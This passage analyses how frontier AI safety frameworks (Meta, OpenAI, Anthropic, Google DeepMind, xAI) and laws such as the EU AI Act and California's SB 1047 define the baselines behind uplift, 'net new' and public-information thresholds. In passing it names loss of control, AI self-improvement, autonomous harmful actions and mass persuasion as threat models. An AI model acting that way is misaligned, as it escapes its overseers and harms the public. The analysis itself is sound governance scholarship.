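Meta said in its April announcement that the update strengthened its standards and safeguards. This is true of the contribution test, which more models are likely to meet. The measures look weaker, because the old text required a pause as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, and the new text has no automatic pause. "Stop" has also become "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than these labels imply, since the 2025 framework also let Meta continue once it had found adequate mitigations.

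### A model that helps greatly but has a substitute

Suppose a model can guide a low-skilled cell through all the laboratory work in a scenario, and a rival has already released a free model that can do the same. Under the 2025 text, the new model is not Critical, because the cell could succeed without it. A literal reading of the definition also rules out High, because a High model does not enable any scenario and this one does. If the model also gives significant uplift, it cannot be Moderate, so none of the three ratings fits.

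Meta presumably meant High to include any model with significant uplift that fell short of Critical. On that reading, the new model would be High if its uplift was significant, which depends on the baseline. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If those people can use the free rival, the new model may show almost no uplift and be rated Moderate, so Meta could release it. If the substitute is instead a scientist the cell could hire, the comparison group does not have that scientist, so the uplift remains large and the model is High.

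Under the 2026 text, the model is High in both cases if the assessor accepts that something replaceable can still be a material factor. Meta kept its definition of an uplift study, so a study could again show only a small uplift. But Meta says it also compares models with the performance of domain experts where possible, and a rival's release does not affect that comparison.

Meta's first ratings under the new wording suggest that it applies the contribution test cautiously. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found elevated chemical and biological risks before mitigations and acceptable risks for deployment in the Meta AI chatbot. The later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rated a variant of the same model High before mitigations because Meta was "unable to rule out" that the model could "materially contribute" to the scenarios. California's SB 53 also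 uses the phrase "materially contribute". After checking that refusals and other mitigations still worked, Meta put the variant's remaining risk at "moderate or lower".

This evidence would not have been enough for a Critical rating under the 2025 necessity test, because failing to rule out a contribution does not show that a scenario depends on the model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers a later version, again defined High by whether a model could substantially contribute to a scenario.

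### "Net new" and its parenthesis

Meta and OpenAI also use a necessity test at an earlier stage, to choose which risks their frameworks cover. Meta's 2025 framework covered an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome was net new if people could not bring it about with existing tools and resources "as described (i.e. at that scale/ by that threat actor/ for that cost)".

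OpenAI adopted a similar list about ten weeks later and added a fifth criterion, that the risk be measurable. It credited Meta's framework in a footnote as a partial influence. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the criteria identify the risks the company should prepare for.

Because of the parenthesis, the assessor asks whether this kind of attacker could cause the outcome without AI, at this scale and for this cost. Without it, the assessor would ask whether anyone could. Governments have built biological weapons, and criminals have run large scams and broken into well-protected companies, so almost no familiar danger would be net new, however much easier AI made it. With the parenthesis, an attack by five people with $50,000 and a biology course can still be net new, because a government's old weapons programme does not show that those five could build the same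 weapon without AI.

Whether an outcome counts as net new depends on how narrowly the company describes it. "A biological attack" is not net new. "A biological attack by novices" may be, and "a biological attack by novices for under $10,000" is more likely to be. The parenthesis therefore raises the same problem as the example of the attacker with $95,000, but the consequences are less objectionable. At the threshold stage, an invented budget could turn a small saving into a reason to stop development. When a company is deciding which risks to track, a narrow description only gets a risk onto the list, and the outcome must still be severe and plausible.

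The parenthesis also explains an apparent conflict in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI tracks only net new outcomes, but says its High thresholds cover capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors". An attack with a known pathogen is an existing kind of danger, but such attacks may be net new if novices can carry them out or if many more happen each year. OpenAI reserves Critical for new kinds of threat with no ready precedent.

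In practice, "net new" has probably excluded little. When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to its research categories in 2025, it said it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI did describe AI self-improvement as net new, but self-improving AI could not exist without AI. The same is true of humans losing control of AI systems, a risk Meta added to its framework in 2026.

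### Which AI the clause takes away

Meta's 2025 framework did not exclude AI from "existing tools and resources", so a risk could drop out of the framework just as it became real. Suppose a company releases the first model that lets novices carry out a certain attack. Novices can then carry out that attack with an existing tool, so the outcome is no longer net new, and Meta would have a reason to stop covering it when assessing its next model.

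OpenAI avoided this by adding "but without access to frontier AI". Meta's 2026 version uses almost the same wording, "but without access to general-purpose AI". It also changes the "i.e." before scale, actor and cost to "e.g.", so an outcome might now count as net new because of some other feature, such as how quickly or secretly an attacker could act.

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable models of the moment, so the models it covers change over time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be free and unremarkable today. If that model no longer counts as frontier AI, a literal reader could put it back in OpenAI's baseline, and an outcome it made possible would stop being net new. OpenAI's example of tools from 2021 is evidence against this reading but does not rule it out. Meta's term, "general-purpose AI", excludes the old model from the baseline as well, because a chatbot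 is still general-purpose after better ones appear.

A specialised system, such as a program that only designs proteins, is not general-purpose, so it stays in Meta's baseline even if it is very new and powerful. It might count as frontier AI under OpenAI's wording, and a reader who took the 2021 example seriously would exclude it from OpenAI's baseline if it appeared after that year. The difference matters most for new biological agents, since Meta lists the use of biological design tools among the abilities relevant to those scenarios. If experts could already create an agent with a specialised tool, Meta would have less reason to call the outcome net new. However, a chatbot that helped less skilled people use the tool could still produce a net new outcome.

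### Cheaper and faster cyberattacks

Meta's cybersecurity scenarios have their own comparator. In 2025, Meta described an AI system breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, for significantly less than the black-market price, in a short time, or both. In 2026, Meta lowered the target's defences to what is typical for that kind of network and required only that AI substantially contribute to the break-in. It also changed the price comparison, so that the attack must now need significantly less money or time than is feasible "within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities".

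Black-market prices fall when criminals start using AI. Suppose hired hackers charge $100,000 for a break-in without AI and $15,000 with today's models, while an attack using a new model costs $10,000. That is a third less than the current black-market price, a saving that an assessor might not consider significant under the 2025 wording. But it is 90% less than the price of an attack without frontier AI, which is clearly a significant saving under the 2026 wording.

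However, Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a highly capable general-purpose model "that we are developing for deployment". If the cyber scenarios use the term in that sense, the assessor removes only Meta's models, and criminals can still use other developers' models. The price to beat would then be $15,000 again. The phrase "within the ecosystem" suggests that Meta meant to exclude all frontier AI, but using "general-purpose AI" in both places would be safer.

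In the 2026 framework, Meta applies similar comparisons to two other cyber scenarios, large-scale fraud and the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. The fraud scenario shows why a strict necessity test would be a poor fit for cybersecurity. People can run scams without AI, but a system that ran thousands of convincing conversations at once could do far more damage for the same money.

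The break-in tests Meta describes estimate what a model can do alone. Meta begins with simple hacking puzzles and rates a model Moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each. A model that does better is provisionally rated High while Meta runs harder tests. It stays High if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network without setting off standard alarms. Meta would need separate evidence to show that the attack was cheaper than one without frontier AI.

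### Two helpers, a lower price and an expert

Suppose a group has a 1% chance of success without AI, a 30% chance with either of two models, and a 31% chance with both. Removing one model lowers the chance from 31% to 30%, and removing both lowers it to 1%. Under Meta's 2025 definition of "uniquely enabling", neither model is necessary, and each developer can cite the other's model as the reason. The current forms of "net new" avoid this because the assessor removes both models and finds that the group would hardly ever succeed. Under Meta's 2026 thresholds, each model can also be rated High as a material factor.

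Courts face a similar problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. If a court holds people liable only when the house would have survived without their fire, it has to excuse both people who started the fires. Some American courts instead ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage, which is close to the approach Meta adopted in 2026.

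Suppose a model cuts the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000. Under a strict necessity test, the saving doesn't count because rich attackers could already succeed. For both companies, the outcome is net new if they describe it as carrying out the attack for $100,000, which was previously impossible. Under Meta's 2025 thresholds, the rating depends on the scenario. If the scenario specifies a group with $200,000, the model may uniquely enable the attack. If it gives no budget, the model is more likely to be rated High, provided the assessor counts lower cost as better performance. In both versions, Meta says it "may take into account monetary costs", which leaves the choice to the assessor. The 2026 wording makes a High rating easier to justify, because a tenfold saving could well be a material factor in whether anyone attempts the attack.

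The new wording is harder to apply to an expert who needed no help. Suppose a weapons scientist succeeds 90% of the time alone and 91% of the time with a model that drafts half of the laboratory protocols. The model fails a necessity test and its uplift is small, but a literal reader could still call it a material factor in the attack because it drafted so much of the protocols. The same reading might also include a word processor. The definition of "substantially contribute" needs some baseline to exclude help that hardly changes the outcome.

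Meta's "net new" criterion can supply a no-AI baseline. If the scientist could carry out the same attack without general-purpose AI for about the same cost, the outcome is not net new and no scenario should cover it. An assessor who also uses this baseline for the contribution test will count the two models and the tenfold saving, but not the help to the scientist. Meta does not say that its assessors combine the criteria this way, but the framework does not rule it out.

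### Risks that nobody has described

A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria before the company tracks it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this now limits the framework to specific dangers that OpenAI can name and measure. OpenAI's earlier framework had a separate category for unknown dangers. In the new version, OpenAI would revise the list after a danger became known, which Mowshowitz thought defeated the purpose of preparing, since a highly capable AI system might cause harm in a way that nobody had listed.

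"Net new" contributes to this problem. To apply it, an assessor needs a description of the outcome, including its scale, attacker and cost, to compare with what people can already do. No such description exists for an outcome that nobody has thought of.

Mowshowitz's main example was persuasion. OpenAI's earlier framework had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. This ability could easily be net new, since no propagandist can cheaply persuade millions of people this way. Mowshowitz thought persuasion was more likely to fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, but conceded that this requirement is sensible because there is less need to prevent a harm in advance if society can deal with it after it begins. But people under the influence of an extremely persuasive model might not want to stop it, so a harm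 that looked reversible could be permanent.

There is still a good case for the criteria. A company can't set a capability threshold for a danger it has not described, or tell when a model has crossed that threshold without a way to measure the capability. Listing every conceivable harm would also spread a limited testing budget thinly. OpenAI keeps some risks that fail the criteria in its research categories, where it develops better tests, and it periodically reviews the tracked list. This approach is reasonable for dangers that OpenAI has named but cannot yet measure well, such as nuclear weapons. It helps less with unknown dangers, and persuasion is not in the research categories either.

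Meta's 2026 framework explains that the "uniquely enable" route to Critical includes new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Meta could therefore restrict a model's development because of a danger it did not understand well enough to measure, provided someone at the company had noticed it.

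## Clauses that leave the baseline unstated: "significantly help" and "lower the barrier"

Many thresholds call for a comparison but specify only one side of it. They use phrases such as "significantly help" a novice, "lower the barrier" to building a weapon or "remove bottlenecks" in hacking, without specifying what was possible before the model. The assessor, instead of the drafter, then has to choose the baseline. For example, the novice might have had only a library, today's internet or a rival's chatbot.

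"Help" is the vaguest of these words, because in ordinary English it doesn't always involve a comparison. Someone who drives a friend to the station has helped, even if the friend could have taken a bus and caught the same train. In this sense, "significantly help" is a contribution test, which a model meets by doing a large part of the work. If "help" does involve a comparison, a model helps only if the novice does better with it than without it, so the result depends on p0.

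"Barrier" is more clearly comparative, but it concerns how many people can do something, not one person's chance of success. Suppose 1,000 people could make a certain weapon with the tools of 2021. Today's internet raises the number to 5,000, free AI models raise it to 45,000, and a new model raises it to 50,000. With the new model, 50 times as many people can make the weapon as with the tools of 2021, 10 times as many as with today's internet alone, and about 11% more than with everything already available. The developer could defend any of these figures as a measure of how far the barrier has fallen.

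### Anthropic's appendix and its removal

Anthropic adopted "significantly help" in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy, replacing the 2023 text, which had listed search engines and textbooks as baselines. A model reached the new weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons, but the main table gave no baseline for that help.

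An appendix to Anthropic's policy gave a baseline. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources", assuming they had funding, up to a year and no specialist expertise at the start. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It said the policy aimed to measure risk relative to the world in 2023, to show how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

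The appendix left unclear whether the baseline included chatbots. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were online resources in 2023, so a literal reader would include them. But including them would hide some of the risk that Anthropic said it wanted to measure. The choice probably made little difference for weapons, because Anthropic thought those early models added little.

Another difference was that the table required help to make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, while the appendix covered "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that could help a novice release a chemical weapon, but not make or obtain one, would meet only the appendix's definition.

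Anthropic used another comparator for safeguards. Once a model needed the stronger protections, testers posing as attackers had to show that real attackers were very unlikely to consistently get information from it that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". This phrase has no date, so safeguards that failed in 2024 could pass unchanged in 2026 because other tools had improved.

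Anthropic kept the 2023 baseline in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. That version also had a higher threshold for help to state weapons programmes, defined as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This definition specifies the team's starting skills and the level it must reach, which is more than "significantly help" does. An assessor would still need to know how far the team could get without the model.

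In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the appendix of detailed thresholds, so "significantly help" lost the published baseline it had had for sixteen months. The rewrite kept the phrase and put it in separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, neither of which had a baseline. The known-weapons threshold still has none in the July 2026 version. These changes don't apply to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which was written to meet California's law and has its own capability tiers.

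### Whether Anthropic's risk report fills the gap

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. The February 2026 Risk Report describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and the control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. This baseline is usable, but it differs from the one in the old appendix. The strongest model tested was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, when the policy still specified 2023-level resources.

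The difference could have affected the result. People using Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the control group scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8. If a group limited to 2023-level resources had scored 22%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9 and Opus 4 would have exceeded the threshold. The 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, so neither ratio is precise. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

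For newer models, Anthropic mostly avoids having to decide what a novice could do without them. It requires the stronger safeguards for any model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, and runs the expensive trials only on weaker models. In practice, the comparator for its most capable models is Opus 4.

The baseline still matters for models that Anthropic keeps under lighter safeguards, such as Claude Sonnet 4. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times the control group's score. Sonnet 4 would have reached the threshold only if the control group's score had fallen to 15%, so its rating was less sensitive to the baseline than Opus 4's.

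The Risk Report also mentions the baseline when discussing how much of an attack's damage to attribute to AI. Anthropic says this depends on the case, including what the attacker would otherwise have done. That is reasonable for explaining an attack after it has happened, but a threshold has to be applied before anyone knows who the attacker is.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

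The February 2026 threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The weapons had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic replaced this threshold with the current test, under which a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and added the footnote about the AI models of 2023.

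The revision widened the range of weapons, because damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is now enough, but it narrowed the kind of help that counts. Suppose a model halves the time a team needs for laboratory work, but the team still has to recruit a world-leading specialist. The model might have met the February wording, but it does not meet the current one.

The new wording seems to have made a difference already. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report found that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the revised threshold. If significant uplift amounts to significant help, those models might have crossed the February threshold, at least for the most destructive weapons. Stating a baseline therefore doesn't make a threshold strict, since the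 revised threshold states one and is harder to reach in this respect than the February version.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought that replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that route. The concern is fair, since a model could also make such a weapon more likely by helping existing experts.

### Accelerating AI research, compared with what

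"Accelerate" also needs a baseline, and Anthropic has had to revise its baseline for AI development several times. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for models that caused "dramatic acceleration" in AI development, defined as two years of progress in one year, at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024. It measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

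The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noted that this was unclear, and in April Anthropic explained that the phrase meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The two can differ widely, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

Anthropic's July text requires AI progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate observed without such help. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools restored it to that pace, it would be twice as fast as without the tools but no faster than in the past. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

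Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this case the trend might simply continue. Someone more interested in how much AI research depended on AI could reasonably prefer the first comparison alone. "Dramatically accelerate" fits both views, and readers can criticize Anthropic's choice only because the company stated it.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI

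Google DeepMind started with a loose baseline and later dropped it. Its first framework, from May 2024, set a threshold for models that significantly enabled non-experts to develop known biological threats, increasing their ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". Other means could include a hired scientist as well as a textbook. The corresponding threshold in the February 2025 version required a substantial increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, with no mention of other means.

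Google DeepMind (2025) said in September that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Under the new definition, a model reaches the first CBRN level if the uplift it gives to actors with low to medium resources, in reference scenarios, results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" still requires a baseline. A reference scenario could supply one by describing what the attacker already has, but the definition does not require it to.

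"Expected harm" differs in substance from "significantly help" because it includes the number of attempts and the damage from each. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. If a model doubles each group's chance, expected deaths rise to 2,000. If the model also encourages another 100 groups to try, they rise to 4,000. The uplift per group is 0.1 percentage points in both cases, but the additional expected harm is three times as large in the second. An assessor therefore needs baselines for both the number of attempts and their chance of success, and the number of attempts is probably harder to estimate.

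Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April and added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains, for less extreme risks than the main thresholds cover. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered these an improvement but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That weakness matters more when the definitions also let the company choose the baseline.

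OpenAI gives a baseline for CBRN weapons but not for the corresponding level of cyber risk. A model reaches Tier 2 for cybersecurity if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations by removing existing bottlenecks" to larger operations. Suppose a criminal group can break into only two companies a month because only one of its members can find software flaws. A model that finds flaws automatically removes that bottleneck. If a free tool already did the same job, a literal reader could say that the new model had no existing bottleneck to remove.

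OpenAI reduces the problem by giving two ways a model can remove bottlenecks: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A tester can check for either by running the model alone, much as with the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The clause introduces both with "including by", so the better reading is that either one is sufficient, and an assessor who reads it that way hardly needs a baseline.

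xAI, whose policy is among those that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, avoided the comparison in another way. In August 2025, its criterion for releasing a system was that the system answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. This measures how well the safeguards work, and a tester can calculate it without a control group. But someone still has to decide which queries to restrict. If xAI restricted only questions that a search engine could not answer, search engines would become the baseline without appearing in the criterion.

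### Barriers in American and European rules

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used similar language. It defined a category of powerful models partly by the risks they posed, such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The order did not specify how high the barrier was before such a model. A model could fall into the category even if its developer had added safeguards, so the relevant comparison was with the model's abilities without those safeguards.

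The missing baseline had little practical effect. The order's reporting requirements initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a figure a company could calculate without studying novices. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses computing power to identify the models with the heaviest duties, but sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the EU market, public safety or society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act therefore compares a model with other models at the frontier, while most company thresholds compare a person who has the model with one who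 does not.

These comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a new frontier model contains a great deal of biological knowledge but gives novices no more practical help than a good library. Its uplift is zero, but it still has high-impact capabilities because it matches the best models. Now suppose a small, free model can guide a novice through an entire dangerous procedure. Its uplift over a library is large, but a strict reader could argue that the danger is not "specific to" the most advanced models, since a much weaker one also creates it.

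The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, prevents most arguments of the second kind. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories with the most advanced models to always assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't leave one out by arguing that weaker models also create it.

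In the Code, the risks from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or greatly increasing the damage they could do. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats this language almost exactly. The second half covers people who have already passed the barrier. If a scientist can make a pathogen unaided and a model explains how to make it spread faster, the model increases the potential damage without lowering the barrier to entry.

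The Code does not specify a baseline for either half, so companies have to choose their own. OpenAI chose the tools of 2021 as its baseline for novices. Another signatory could use today's internet and give a similar model a lower rating. Regulators can question a company's reasoning, but they can't hold the company to a fixed baseline date because the wording of the risk doesn't include one.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for US federal law has a similar gap, because it uses "materially contribute" in a definition that states no baseline. Anthropic also proposes that federal law override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the proposal's strictest measures, and then only for particular functions. Much of California's law could therefore remain in force, including its exclusion for certain publicly accessible information. A company might then have to assess the same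 answer twice, once with that exclusion and once without.

### The case for silence and the case against it

The main argument for leaving out the baseline is that any fixed one goes out of date, and that no experiment can fully recreate the internet of an earlier year. Anthropic argues more broadly that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants companies to make a strong case for safety instead, using whatever method they choose. It admits that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

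Leaving the baseline unstated can also make a company more cautious. If a threshold counts only advantages over search engines, a company might feel entitled to ignore a model that collects scattered public facts into a usable plan. Under "significantly help", the company can treat that plan as dangerous without first amending its policy. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 suggests that such caution is realistic, since the company strengthened the safeguards even though the trial result was below the level it had set.

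But the same freedom lets a developer choose the baseline after seeing the results. Suppose a trial compares users of a new model with one group that has textbooks, one that has today's internet and one that has today's internet and free AI models. If the new model's users greatly outperform the first two groups but not the third, the developer can call the third comparison the realistic one. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer would have made the same choice if the results had been different.

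Writing the baseline into the policy makes such a change visible. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, and the company must record it in the public change log. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, interprets ambiguous phrases. In 2025, Anthropic would have had to amend the policy to move from a 2023 baseline to a present-day one, but for known weapons it now only has to decide what "significantly help" means.

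Mowshowitz doubts that written thresholds bind companies very tightly. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions seem good so far. Even so, he wants companies to honour thresholds when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because advance commitments are meant to help them resist rationalising under pressure. Leaving the baseline unstated weakens such a commitment, since the company can deny that its model crossed the threshold.

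Outside reviewers could question why a company chose one comparison over another. Under Anthropic's policy, they are supposed to judge the reasoning in its risk reports, but the policy requires a full review only when a report both covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can request a review in other cases. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

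On balance, the case for stating the baseline is stronger. The need for flexibility is a good reason not to fix one baseline for many years, but it does not justify leaving the baseline open until the results are in. A company could publish the baseline before each round of tests, as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance. If it changed the baseline for the next round, it could report the results against both the old and new baselines, so that readers would not mistake a change of comparator for a change in the model. This would take little extra writing, since Anthropic's old appendix set out in one sentence the resources, time, money and expertise it assumed.

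## Publicly accessible information in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Companies can rewrite their own comparator clauses, as Anthropic has done several times, but not a statute, so a poor choice of words in a law may last much longer. California's legislature has passed two AI safety bills with a comparator, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, both by Senator Scott Wiener. In each bill, the comparator is a carve-out from a legal definition. It excludes harm or risk that comes from information people can get elsewhere.

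Unlike most company thresholds, the California carve-outs compare the model's information with what is already public, so an assessor can apply them without knowing the probability of success without the model (p0) or with it (p1). Suppose a novice succeeds 2% of the time with a public library and 12% of the time with a model that explains the same library's books. The uplift is ten percentage points, but the developer could argue that all of it comes from public information and is therefore excluded under the law.

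### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had taken about a tenth as many operations to train.

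A covered model that was fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, became a new covered model if the extra training cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Lighter modifications counted as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer's duties extended to them. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the cost thresholds. As Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047*, the computing threshold could exempt models that met the cost threshold but could not add models that fell below it.

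The bill's central term was "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it, and other harms of comparable severity.

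Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The carve-out was part of the definition of critical harm, so it affected all three duties.

### From difficulty to access

The first drafts of SB 1047 had no exception for public information. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2024 hearing, describes a test based on "hazardous capability". A model had this capability if people could use it to cause one of the listed harms and causing that harm would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. A developer that could reasonably rule out such a capability before training avoided most of the bill's safeguards.

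This test was close to a company's uplift threshold. The baseline was everything except covered models, and a model had to make a significant difference compared with that baseline. A model that collected scattered public facts in a week could meet the test if the same search would otherwise take eight months. By June, the baseline also included covered models that qualified for an exemption because they lacked hazardous capabilities.

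The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the difficulty test in June. It objected that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The example is weaker than the committee suggested, since the draft covered autonomous harm only above $500 million, and a person could not easily cause that much damage with a knife. But the committee was right that the test was poorly suited to autonomous harm. When a model acts on its own, there may be no person trying to cause the harm, and so no one whose chances of success an assessor could compare with and without the model.

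Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore proposed to exclude harm from information a model provides "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". It described this exemption as narrower, and the exemption did stop covering harmful actions. But it could be wider for information, because a developer could reply that every fact was public even if the model had saved someone eight months of searching. Such a model might have had a hazardous capability under the old test.

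The committee admitted two other flaws. One was that AI developers would in effect inherit the protections of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The other was that the information online might itself have come from an advanced AI model. Wiener promised to keep working on the language.

According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), the Assembly amended the bill four times after that hearing. The last draft, dated August 22, already contained the final carve-out, which excluded harm from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. The words "reasonably" and "ordinary person" partly restored the concern with difficulty that the committee had removed in June.

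### SB 1047's wording, phrase by phrase

The carve-out applied to harm caused or materially enabled by "information" that the model outputs. Suppose a model gives someone a ten-step method for an attack, with nine steps found in textbooks and one that is a trade secret. If the attack would have failed without the secret step, information that was not public materially enabled the harm, and the developer could not rely on the carve-out just because the other nine steps were public.

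"Otherwise" means apart from the model. The word should prevent a developer from relying on a web page where a user has pasted the model's answer, but it is unclear whether the developer could rely on copies of that page once they appear on many other sites. The bill also did not specify when the information had to be public. If a secret leaked after the model revealed it but before anyone used it, the developer would argue that the information was public when the harm occurred.

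"Reasonably" qualifies how easy access must be. A journal article that costs $40 is probably reasonably accessible. A document that exists only on paper in one foreign library is also public, but a court could well decide that it is not reasonably accessible. A password-protected criminal forum is harder to classify, because anyone might get in but most people would not know how.

The meaning of "by an ordinary person" depends on whether accessing information includes understanding it. Anyone can download a virology paper, but very few people can follow it. If access means obtaining a copy, the carve-out covers the paper and any model output that repeats it. If access means obtaining the information in a form the person can use, the developer cannot rely on the paper, and harm resulting from a model's plain-language explanation of it could count as a critical harm.

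The first meaning fits the words better, because people speak of having access to a document whether or not they can understand it. The phrase "ordinary person" still has a purpose on this reading, since it rules out sources that only a professional could reach, such as a database restricted to accredited laboratories. The second meaning fits the bill's aim better, because the danger comes from people who could not have used the original paper.

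The last phrase excludes covered models and their derivatives as alternative sources. A developer therefore could not show that information was publicly accessible by pointing to a rival's largest model, or to a search engine whose AI summaries came from such a model. But a chatbot that cost $50 million to train was not a covered model, however capable it was, so if it gave the same information to anyone who asked, that information was accessible from another source.

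The wording only partly fixed the problem of AI-written web pages. Suppose a covered model writes an online article with a dangerous detail that no human has published. A literal reading could treat the website as the source and apply the carve-out, while a reading based on the detail's origin would treat the covered model as the source and not apply it. The origin-based reading makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could gain an exemption whenever its users published enough of its model's answers. However, it is much harder to apply, since many pages do not reveal who or what wrote them.

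### How much the carve-out would have exempted

Supporters of the bill often treated the carve-out as broad. The LessWrong post *my takes on SB 1047* said that cases where a model provides already publicly accessible information don't count. An unsigned guide, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, said the bill covered only "marginal risks" and not "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable".

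Taken to its limit, this reading could mean that the bill exempted nearly everything except new intellectual work. Developers train models largely on public text, so most facts in a model's output also appear in a book, paper or web page. Only output containing a new invention or discovery, such as a new weapon or a previously unknown way into a computer system, would give people information they could not find elsewhere.

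A commenter replied to the LessWrong post that the bill exempted only public information that was reasonably accessible to an ordinary person, not all public information. A developer could therefore be liable for repeating public information that is hard to access. The reply is correct about the text, and the post's summary left out this key qualifier. Its effect depends on what access means. The exemption covers most published science if an ordinary person only has to be able to obtain a document, but excludes most of it if the person also has to understand it.

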